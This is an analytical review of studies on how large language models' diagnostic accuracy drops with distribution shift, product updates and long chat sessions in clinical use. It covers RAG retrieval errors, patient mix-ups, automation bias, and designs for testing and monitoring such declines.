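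In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the answer options in 100 MedQA questions, replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Accuracy fell for all six models, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. It fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that reason at length before answering, and most for Llama-3.3-70B, which dropped from 80.9% to 42.6%.

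Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning, since the clinical problem is the same in both versions. But choosing "none" is a somewhat different task, because a model must rule out every other option instead of just finding the best one. That is hard to do when the question asks for the "most likely" diagnosis. Label shift may also contribute, because if "none" is rarely correct in the examinations a model learned from, avoiding it is usually right. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions, with DeepSeek-R1's drop amounting to six.

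A larger gap appears when the model has to collect the findings itself. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. In one format, the model received the complete case in a single prompt. In the other, it started with one sentence about the patient and had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and request examinations and tests.

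The researchers also ran a third version to find out why accuracy differed. They took the transcripts of GLM 5.3 Flash, an open model that had done best in the consultations, removed its diagnoses, and asked each of the other six models for a diagnosis based on them.

| Model | Complete case | Own consultation | GLM's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
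| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model lost between 24.8 and 36.5 points in its own consultations. These figures count partly correct diagnoses as correct. When only fully correct diagnoses count, GLM scored 36.6% in the consultations and GPT-6 Luna scored 27.6%.

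Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly at gathering evidence. The transcripts support this for the weaker models. When given the questions asked by GLM, a better interviewer, Llama 4 Scout recovered 24.4 of the 34.3 points it had lost, while GPT-6 Luna recovered only 8.9 of 36.5. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remainder to findings that GLM never asked for. The complete cases do include every test result, and some of these may point straight to the diagnosis.

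But the complete case and the transcript also differ in form, because one is a single message and the other is a conversation of up to 50 turns. Some of the remaining loss could come from the conversation itself. The researchers could have tested this by rewriting the findings in each transcript as a single message, which would keep the evidence the same. Without that comparison, GPT-6 Luna's 27.6-point drop from its first score to its last is an upper limit on any harm from the long conversation, and the true figure is probably far lower.

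The earlier turns concern the same patient, as in Rao and colleagues' staged cases, so the criterion f(h, x) = f(x) doesn't apply. The study is evidence of a serious shift between examinations and practice, but not of a decline in accuracy from one patient to the next.

The gap widens further when real people use the models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three models or to a control group that could use any other source. Each participant read scenarios about an illness at home and had to decide what care to seek and which conditions might be responsible. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than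 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's.

The chat records show the loss happened in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and users supplied more later in only seven of those. Many users then left the right condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. A more accurate model would not necessarily solve this second problem.

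The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The finding about simulated patients may stay true for longer. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Its performance on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did. The simulated patient in *Hx2Dx* answers from a fixed script and may therefore also be more helpful than a frightened person at home.

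### Changes behind the same product name

A model can also change while the patients stay the same. A company can replace the model behind a product such as ChatGPT, or alter its settings, without changing the product's name. The correct answers can change as well, for example when a new edition of a treatment guideline appears. This is a concept shift for a model that still follows the old edition.

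Researchers look for changes over time by repeating the same questions. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 the same 102 questions about bowel disease on three dates in 2024, using a separate chat for each question. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Format | Day 0 | Day 15 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
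| Multiple choice (51 questions) | 46 | 47 | 43 |
| True or false (51 questions) | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| Both (102 questions) | 93 | 94 | 93 |

The paper treats the fall in accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, from 92.2% on day 15 to 84.3% on day 180, as a sign of drift. Between those days, seven answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Accuracy on the true-or-false questions improved over the same months, and the total score was the same at the end as at the start. The study also doesn't document any update to the model, so it offers little evidence that ChatGPT-4 got worse.

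Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, gave six assistants, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3, the same 90 questions about chronic lung disease every day for a week in December 2025. They started a new session for each question. No assistant showed a significant change from day to day. On the 60 questions with a fixed answer, the six together got 337 of 360 right on the first day and 332 on the last, and the daily total never exceeded 341.

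The other 30 questions required written explanations, which the researchers graded as high, moderate or low quality. Ten of the 18 low-quality answers came on the first day. Six competing products are unlikely to have improved in the same week, so the grading may have become more lenient as the researchers read more of the similar answers. Separate tests for each assistant would easily miss this, because each gave only 30 such answers a day.

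A week is too short to rule out changes over months. Two of the six products, Grok and Manus, also displayed no version number, so a user could not check from the screen whether the model had changed.

### Drift and decline within a session

A decline caused by a model update and a decline within a long session look the same to a doctor, because in both cases the chatbot used to give better answers. An update can lower accuracy in every chat, including new ones, whereas a decline within a session affects only conversations with many earlier cases and should disappear in a fresh session on the same day.

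The effect of session length is easiest to confuse with the effect of a change in the model or the patients when one conversation runs for weeks. Suppose a clinic enters ten cases a day into the same chat, and the company replaces the model after the fifth day. If the new model is worse at these cases, accuracy drops from case 51 onward, and on a chart of accuracy against case number, the drop looks like a limit on session length. The same pattern can appear if difficult cases tend to come late in the week.

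Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and take an effect of the chat history for a change in the model. This could happen if they repeat a set of questions every month in the same chat, because each round adds to the history. Al-waqeerah and colleagues and Ozturk and colleagues avoided this by opening new chats, but both teams used the products' standard settings, so memory features may still have carried over information from earlier chats.

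An update could also change how well a product handles long sessions without affecting new ones. For example, a company might change how its software shortens old messages, which would alter f(h, x) but leave f(x) unchanged. Neither of the two repeat studies could have detected this, because both used a new chat for every question.

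## Which clinical uses are exposed, and what could go wrong?

Doctors using the same language model can face different risks, because the software around the model controls how much text about other patients accompanies each new question. A tool that sends one visit at a time builds up no history, while a general chat left open through a shift collects every case. Published trials of one well-documented clinical tool found no patient harmed by the length of a session, but that tool sends one visit at a time. A US government search of hospital safety reports found no such harm either, though the reporting system had no category for AI.

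### What each design sends to the model

The table compares five designs by what the model receives when a clinician asks about a new patient.

| Design | What reaches the model | Text about other patients | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated call per visit | Fixed instructions and the notes of the current visit | None | Penda Health's AI Consult |
| Assistant opened inside one patient's record | That patient's record and earlier questions about it | None, unless the record contains a mix-up | A chat window built into a record system |
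| General chat left open through a shift | Everything in the chat so far, or a shortened version | Grows with each case | VA GPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, ChatGPT for Clinicians |
| Agent working through a list of patients | The list, plus tool results for patients already done | Large from the start, and growing | The single agent tested by Klang and colleagues |
| RAG assistant that searches with the chat history | The question, the history and the passages that both helped to select | Depends on whether the chat covers several patients | An experimental assistant for a heart guideline |

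Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of AI Consult that Penda introduced in January 2025. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the model the visit notes so far, a summary of clinical guidelines, and sample replies graded green, yellow or red. A red reply opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge.

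As described, the input includes nothing from earlier patients, so the fortieth visit of the day should be no different from the first. The sample replies may influence the answer, as examples in a prompt usually do, but they are the same in every call, so their influence cannot grow over the day.

An error can still carry over from one step of a visit to the next. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues note in a later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, that clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the notes. The next call then sends those notes to the model. A wrong suggestion copied early in the visit could therefore reach the model again at the diagnosis stage, looking like the clinician's own observation. An assistant built into a patient's record could have the same problem over months if old notes include model-drafted text.

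The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses general-purpose AI chat tools on a large scale. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), VA provides two such tools for work with patient information, and staff enter clinical details along with an instruction. Of the 135 instructions that staff had shared in an internal app, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other clinical purposes. Diagnosis is at most a small part of this sample, but a note containing another patient's finding can mislead whoever makes the next diagnosis.

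ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for verified clinicians in the United States, is closer to diagnosis support. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* includes "reasoning through differentials" (weighing possible diagnoses) among the product's common uses. The product also has projects and memory, so a new chat may start with earlier context. Hospitals can buy a separate version with central controls, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (2026) lists Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai among its first users.

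OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a product for patients that brings together a person's own health information. The product's conversation history should mostly concern one patient, although a parent who asks about two sick children would face, on a smaller scale, the doctor's problem of having several patients in one history.

The number of cases clinicians enter in one chat is unknown. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* reports that 81% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey use AI professionally, but that figure covers every kind of professional use. VA cannot measure how widely its staff use the chat tools for clinical care, let alone how long they keep a chat open.

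### A search that follows the conversation

RAG usually makes answers more reliable. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, giving models passages from a German surgical guideline cut the rate of hallucinated content from 42% to 4%, as scored by an automated judge. The benefit depends on finding the right passages, and a long conversation can interfere with the search.

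Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, built an assistant that answers questions from the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline on chronic coronary disease. They had a model write 50 questions on related topics and the assistant answer them, producing a history of 50 exchanges. They then asked one test question 100 times with no history and 100 times after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 exchanges.

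In the test question, a patient who had had bypass surgery after a heart attack asked which anti-clotting drug patients should take for life, how strongly the guideline recommends it, and when doctors may temporarily add a second drug. GPT-5, acting as the judge, classed 5 of the 100 answers as hallucinated when there was no history and 40 after ten exchanges. Between 20 and 50 exchanges, the number stayed between 37 and 44.

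Jung and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a failure of the search, which works in four steps:

1. The software cuts the guideline into overlapping pieces of 1,000 characters. An embedding model turns each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces on similar subjects have similar lists.
2. When a question arrives, the software produces a list of numbers for the search. The chat history influences this list as well as the question.
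3. The software selects the five pieces whose lists are most similar to the search list.
4. GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the question, the five pieces and the chat history.

The test question was about bypass surgery patients who don't need anticoagulants. With no conversation history, the search found a passage that recommends lifelong aspirin after bypass surgery. After ten exchanges, it returned a passage about patients with stents who also take anticoagulants, which was closer to the subject of the earlier conversation.

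A simple calculation shows why the error rate might jump and then level off. Suppose the bypass passage has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.5 to the history, while the stent passage has 0.7 and 0.8. If the history makes up a share w of the search, the two scores are

bypass passage: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.9 − 0.4w

stent passage: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.7 + 0.1w.

The stent passage ranks higher when w exceeds 0.4. The test question has about 60 words. If each earlier exchange has 150 words and the software joins all the text together, the history makes up 71% of the search after one exchange, 96% after ten and 99% after fifty. With these invented similarities, the search would fail after one exchange, and the result would be the same after ten or fifty.

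Jung and colleagues tested no conversation lengths between zero and ten exchanges, and they don't specify how their software combines the history with the question. Accuracy could therefore start to decline anywhere in that range, so limiting a chat to a few questions might not prevent the problem.

### What the 40% measures

The jump from 5 to 40 is far too large to be chance, but it describes one question in one conversation. The 100 runs measure how reliably the assistant handles that situation, not how often it would get other questions wrong. Repeating the question is still useful, because a single run after ten exchanges would have had a 60% chance of showing no problem. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* describes a similar problem in a study of 362 breast cancer patients, where only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated the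 same query.

The judge also checked answers only against the five retrieved passages, not the whole guideline, so a correct statement counts as a hallucination if the search missed the passage that contains it. A worse search therefore raises the hallucination rate even if the advice stays just as good.

The one flagged answer that Jung and colleagues print correctly recommends lifelong aspirin. The judge objected to two labels for the strength of a recommendation, "Class I" for the second drug after an acute coronary event and "Class IIb, Level B" for the second drug after bypass surgery. Its stated reason is that neither label appears in the retrieved text. Jung and colleagues say the answer contains an incorrect class, but the judge's explanation doesn't show that either label is wrong.

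The label may still be a mistake. The stent passage uses the label "IIb B" for a different recommendation, about patients with atrial fibrillation, and the model may have wrongly applied it to the bypass question. It is unclear whether that passage and the flagged answer come from the same run.

According to the judge's notes, the retrieved text for the flagged answer included the advice on aspirin after bypass surgery. At least one of the five passages was therefore relevant, so a search failure alone doesn't explain this example either. The model may also have been imitating its earlier answers. Ten earlier answers about the same guideline probably contained many labels such as "Class I", and a model that continues the pattern would add them even without a source.

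The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the history reached both the search and the model that wrote the answer. Jung and colleagues recommend keeping the history out of the search, but they did not test this. Their history also consisted of related questions about heart disease, not questions about unrelated patients. In a mixed session, a question about asthma could pull up passages about the previous patient's heart failure, though this is also untested. The study is good evidence that a chat history can badly disrupt a RAG assistant, but the 40% figure applies only to the assistant they tested.

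### Another patient's findings

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot in the same session about two men in their fifties with chest pain, one of whom has kidney failure. If the chatbot mixes up which man has kidney failure, it might advise against a scan that the man without it needs, and fail to warn about the same scan for the man who has it.

Details carried over from a previous patient are hard to tell apart from details the model invented. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 replies from the first version of AI Consult and found invented or inaccurate content in 50. Eight of these contradicted the clinician's notes. For example, one reply stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the notes didn't mention hydration. That version sent the model only the current visit,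 so the statement could not have come from another patient's notes. In an open chat, it could have been invented or taken from the previous patient.

Removing names protects privacy but may make mix-ups between patients more likely. Penda's software strips names, contact details and identity numbers from the notes before they reach the model. This does no harm when each call contains one patient, but in a chat kept open for 40 patients, names would help show which finding belongs to whom. Without them, two men with chest pain may differ only in their ages and test results. A neutral case number would keep them apart without identifying anyone.

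A mix-up can also disclose private information. Clinicians use these products to draft referral letters and patient instructions. If a sentence about one patient's HIV treatment appears in another patient's letter, it is both a clinical error and a privacy breach, and it can remain in the second patient's record long after the chat ends.

OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT for Clinicians not to enter protected health information without a signed agreement, and warns that third-party apps connected to the chat may have their own privacy terms. Instructions alone don't keep identifying details out of a chat. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes chatbots for rheumatology patients. Users were told not to enter personal data, but the software did not remove it automatically and, during the study, had no routine for deleting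 stored conversations. If the wrong person opens one long chat about many patients, they can see information about all of those patients.

### A repeated diagnosis or a missing warning

Boostani and colleagues saw that Gemini tended to repeat earlier diagnoses. This matters most when someone has sorted the cases, for example when an agent works through all the week's referrals for suspicious moles.

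A dropped safety instruction is harder to notice. If the chatbot stops following a standing instruction to name the most dangerous possible diagnosis, each later answer can still be accurate while leaving that diagnosis out. AI Consult avoids this risk by sending its instructions with every call. Korom and colleagues report that Penda added examples to make sure missing vital signs would trigger a red alert, and the model receives those examples at every visit.

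### Wrong advice after a run of good answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to. A dropped safety instruction could lead to an error of omission.

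*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that resembles a session in which a model's accuracy declines. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

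| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But all the readers saw ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much those added to their trust. They might have followed wrong suggestions almost as often without them. The suggestions were also simulated image ratings, not a chatbot's written diagnoses.

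Other experiments support the general finding. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants much less accurate than they were without AI. The paper also reports that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. The AI's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

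Many clinicians ignore AI advice, including good advice. In the randomized trial of AI Consult, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases. Since 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, clinicians must have failed to fully follow sound advice in most of the unjustified cases.

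The review of AI Consult's first version suggests the opposite. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits, yet they fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 replies that contained potentially harmful advice (58%). Bad advice was not necessarily more persuasive, because the most common problem in these replies was inappropriate medication, and a new prescription visibly changes the notes, while a good reply that agrees with the clinician does not. Follow-up reviews found that the advice harmed no patients.

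Two other trials also found little sign of overreliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, so the physicians with access apparently failed to use much of its output.

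In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's advice wholesale. But the notes could also look alike if the advice usually matched what the doctors would have written anyway, and the result doesn't show what doctors do when the advice is wrong.

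Over a long session, a change in how carefully the doctor checks the model's answers could matter more than a change in the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases and the doctor catches 80% of the errors, so that 2 patients in 100 receive an uncorrected wrong answer. If accuracy falls by five percentage points and the doctor stays equally careful, the number rises to 3. If accuracy stays the same but the doctor, reassured by a morning of good answers, catches only 40% of the errors, it rises to 6. If both happen, it rises to 9.

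These rates are assumptions, and none of the experiments measured how checking changes over a shift. A doctor who checks the first ten answers carefully and then relaxes is checking most carefully when the session history is shortest.

### Why incident reports would miss it

The trial of AI Consult recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths. Independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and that finding modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. A trial of AI Consult that large would still not test long sessions, because the tool sends each visit to the language model separately.

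There is much less evidence from general chats. The VA Office of Inspector General found no mention of AI when it searched a patient safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. One of VA's online forums about its chat tools had 10,997 active users over 90 days, so the lack of reports more likely reflects how staff report incidents than an absence of errors.

The system's list of causes did not include AI, and VA could not identify notes that a chat tool had helped to write. The AI lead at the patient safety centre told the inspectors that a safety manager might file an incident under the patient's outcome without recognising that a chatbot had played a part. VA now plans to add an AI category.

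Adding an AI category to incident reports would still not identify harm from a long session. A blood result from the wrong patient looks like a copying mistake, and a repeated common diagnosis looks like ordinary misjudgement. A missing warning may leave nothing in the record to investigate. To find a session effect, an investigator would need the full chat and the same model's answer to the same case in a fresh session. By the time anyone investigates, the clinician may have deleted the chat, the company may have replaced the model, or the software may have reduced the earlier cases to a summary that nobody can read.

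Even with the full chat and the original model, a single rerun could mislead an investigator. In Jung and colleagues' test, 60 of the 100 answers after ten exchanges passed the judge, and five of the 100 with no history failed. An investigator who ran a case once with the history and once without it could easily see no difference. Learning whether the history had made the error more likely would take many runs.

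## Can testing and monitoring catch the decline?

Before a clinic starts using a model, testers can check for a decline by giving it the same cases early and late in a session. About 250 cases with confirmed diagnoses can be enough to detect a fall of five percentage points. Detecting the same fall during use is much harder, because one session contains too few cases and the true diagnosis often isn't known until weeks later. The obvious warning signs may also miss the decline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* found that most of them indicated no problem while accuracy collapsed.

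### A test of session length

Jung and colleagues came close to the right design when they asked one question after histories of different lengths. A test of diagnosis support would do the same with a few hundred unrelated cases:

1. Collect 250 test cases with confirmed diagnoses, in roughly the mix that the clinic sees. Mark in advance every case in which a wrong answer could lead to serious harm.
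2. Give the model each case in a fresh session with memory switched off, then repeat the whole run. The difference between the two runs shows how much the answers vary by chance.
3. Shuffle 99 other cases into ten random orders, and have the model work through each order in its own session.
4. Place every test case at positions 10, 50 and 100 of these sessions. Position 1 needs no separate run, because the first case of a session is already in a fresh session.
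5. Compare the answer at each later position with the answer to the same case in a fresh session.
6. Report dangerous misses separately from overall accuracy.

The random order avoids the problem in the periodontology examination, where harder topics came later. Using ten orders also reduces the effect of any one order that happens to put several similar patients just before the test cases. Since Gemini tended to repeat a diagnosis after a long run of it, a careful tester would add a few sessions with the cases sorted by diagnosis.

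At the lengths assumed earlier, running a complete 100-case session for each of the 250 test cases would take about 876 million input tokens. Because the model keeps no memory of its own, the tester can instead save the history after 9, 49 and 99 cases and attach a different test case to a copy of it each time. This takes about 62 million tokens if each test case follows one of the ten orders.

With this shortcut, 25 test cases share each history, so their results are not fully independent, and the analysis has to allow for differences between sessions. The shortcut also bypasses the chat app, which may drop or summarise old messages, so a smaller test in the product itself should follow.

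Comparing each case's result in a fresh session with its result late in a long one makes the test much more sensitive. In the table's invented example of 250 cases, accuracy falls from 90.0% in fresh sessions to 84.8% at position 100.

| | Right at position 100 | Wrong at position 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in a fresh session | 207 | 18 |
| Wrong in a fresh session | 5 | 20 |

A paired test (McNemar's test) ignores the 227 cases that were right both times or wrong both times. Chance alone would split the other 23 at least as unevenly as 18 to 5 only about 1% of the time. Treating the two runs as separate groups of patients would give a p-value of about 0.08, and the tester might wrongly conclude that accuracy had not changed.

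Dangerous misses need to be counted separately because they can increase with little change in overall accuracy. A model could miss three more heart attacks but correctly diagnose three more sprained ankles, and its overall accuracy would stay the same. Even if a model misses none of n dangerous cases in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, or 4.9% for 60 cases.

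### Removing the model's own replies

The most detailed attempt to measure a decline turn by turn comes from outside medicine. Ali Şenol, a computer engineer at Tarsus University in Turkey, ran two experiments for *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* and decided on his main analyses before computing the results.

In the first, he used 48 school mathematics problems, each split into four to nine pieces of information. The models received one piece per turn and could either answer or reply that they needed more information. In one version, the software sent the whole conversation again at each turn. In the other, it left out the model's earlier replies.

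| Model | Solved with its own replies | Solved without them | Solved only with | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 (68.8%) | 43 of 48 (89.6%) | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 (85.4%) | 46 of 48 (95.8%) | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 (6.3%) | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 2 | 16 |

The losses for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral were statistically significant, but Llama's smaller loss was not. Mistral often failed because it kept asking for more information when it already had everything, which fits models' tendency to continue patterns in their input.

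A medical version of this experiment would keep the earlier case descriptions in the chat but delete the model's diagnoses. Deleting replies also shortens the input, so Şenol doesn't attribute the whole loss to the content of the replies. The pieces in the original experiment also belonged to a single problem, while the medical cases would come from unrelated patients.

### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

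For the second experiment, Şenol built 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, liquids in a laboratory and project milestones. Each message reported some events and included a question. For example, one message might report a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse, and a later question might be how many crates the warehouse now holds. A separate program kept exact records and calculated every correct answer.

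He adjusted the difficulty of the questions to each model beforehand and controlled it throughout, so that harder questions could not explain a fall in accuracy. Each model had 30 conversations in two versions. In one version it received the full history, and in the other it received only the new message and a verified summary, which was the exact current state according to the program.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
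|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10%, almost all of it within the first 20 turns. In the conversations that stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with the summary. Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the summary.

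Accuracy would probably fall much less in a session of unrelated patients, because diagnosing the eightieth patient requires no information about the other 79. To answer a stock question at turn 80, a model has to combine deliveries and transfers from many earlier messages. The closer medical parallel is one patient's long hospital stay, in which the drug list and fluid balance change every day. The summary combines the earlier stock changes, shortens the input and removes the model's earlier mistakes, so the experiment can't show which of the three changes helped most.

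All the models were also much weaker than today's best models. This was partly deliberate, because a decline can't be measured if a model answers everything correctly. Şenol excluded a stronger open model, Gemma 4 31B, because even his hardest questions were too easy for it, so its performance over 100 turns remains unknown.

### Warning signs that stayed quiet

Nobody knows the correct answer at once in real use, so Şenol looked for a substitute that software could measure during the conversation. He tested three:

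- Consistency is how often the model gives the same final answer when it replies several times to the same input.
- Coherence is the absence of contradictions between one step of the model's reasoning and the next.
- Stability is how similar the wording of the repeated replies is.

Budget limits meant that he had complete repeated replies only for GPT-4o-mini. The table shows its scores with the full history.

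| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell slowly, and between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved. According to Şenol, a model that is wrong about the stock can still reason coherently from that error and reach the same wrong number every time. A doctor who presses "regenerate" three times in a long chat and gets the same diagnosis each time may therefore learn very little, since all three replies start from the same history.

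He also fed the measures into standard drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when a series of numbers moves away from its normal level. No signal qualified as an early warning, which required triggering before a detector that tracked accuracy itself, limiting false alarms, and doing both in more than one model.

The detectors failed partly because of their design. The main version needed 20 answers to form its first average and then ignored the next 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, long after the collapse. Even a faster detector needs a period of normal behaviour for comparison, and these conversations had none because accuracy fell from the first turn.

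Conversations with the verified summary were a fairer test, because accuracy there changed mainly when Şenol made the questions harder. Given the true accuracy, the original detector caught 6 of 18 such conversations for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence caught 11 and 16, respectively, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations whose difficulty stayed constant. Şenol later removed the delay, and the new detector caught 13 to 15 of 18 when given true accuracy but only 5 to 8 when given coherence.

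### How many cases a monitor needs

Poor signals were only half of the difficulty. A single session also has too few answers to reveal a moderate fall, even if someone scores every one of them correctly. Şenol derives the smallest drop that a simple monitor can detect:

δ ≥ [ z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ] / √n.

Here p₀ is the normal accuracy, p₁ is the accuracy after the drop, δ is the difference between them, and n is the number of scored answers. The value z₁₋α sets the chance of a false alarm (1.645 for 5%), and z_β sets the chance of catching a real drop (0.842 for 80%).

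Suppose the normal accuracy is 80% and the monitor has 20 scored answers from one session. A drop to 56% only just meets the condition:

(1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.496) / √20 = 1.076 / 4.47 ≈ 0.24.

With only twenty answers, a drop in accuracy of less than about 24 percentage points would usually go unnoticed, because a model with a constant accuracy of 80% will often get 14 or 18 of them right.

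Combining the same stretch of several sessions makes a drop easier to detect, but the benefit grows only with the square root of the number of sessions. Every repeated check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to be stricter, which makes detection harder. The table uses a normal accuracy of 80% and 20 answers per session. Its last column shows Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors, which had to find the drop within 33 turns.

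| Sessions combined | Smallest drop, one check | Smallest drop, 67 checks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | About 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | 10 points |

A medical monitor would need to find smaller changes. To detect a fall from 90% to 85% with one check, the same formula gives

n = [ (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 250 scored cases.

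All 250 cases have to come from late in a session. If a doctor sees 40 patients per session and the monitor uses the last ten, collecting them takes 25 sessions, provided that every patient eventually has a confirmed diagnosis. The 250 cases are also enough only if the clinic already knows the 90% figure. If it has to estimate that figure from early cases, it needs about 540 early cases and 540 late ones. The paired test needs fewer because each case serves as its own comparison.

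An alarm system also needs its own trial. When Şenol combined six conversations at a time, a detector found all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. But he had only two combined series per model in which difficulty stayed constant, and one of Gemma's set off a false alarm. Even if neither series had set off an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 78%. By the formula used above for dangerous misses, a clinic would need 59 constant-difficulty series without an alarm before it could claim a rate below 5%.

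### Checks during use

The methods for live monitoring differ mainly in cost and in how soon they give a result.

| Method | Cost | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Control cases | An extra request with the full history (69,700 tokens at position 100) | At once |
| Asking again in a fresh session | An extra request without the history (400 tokens) | At once |
| Combining results by position | Record-keeping across many sessions | After the true diagnoses |
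| Token entropy | Access to the model's internal probabilities | At once |
| Stated confidence | One more line in each answer | At once |
| Clinician review | Several minutes of a doctor's time per case | Hours or days |

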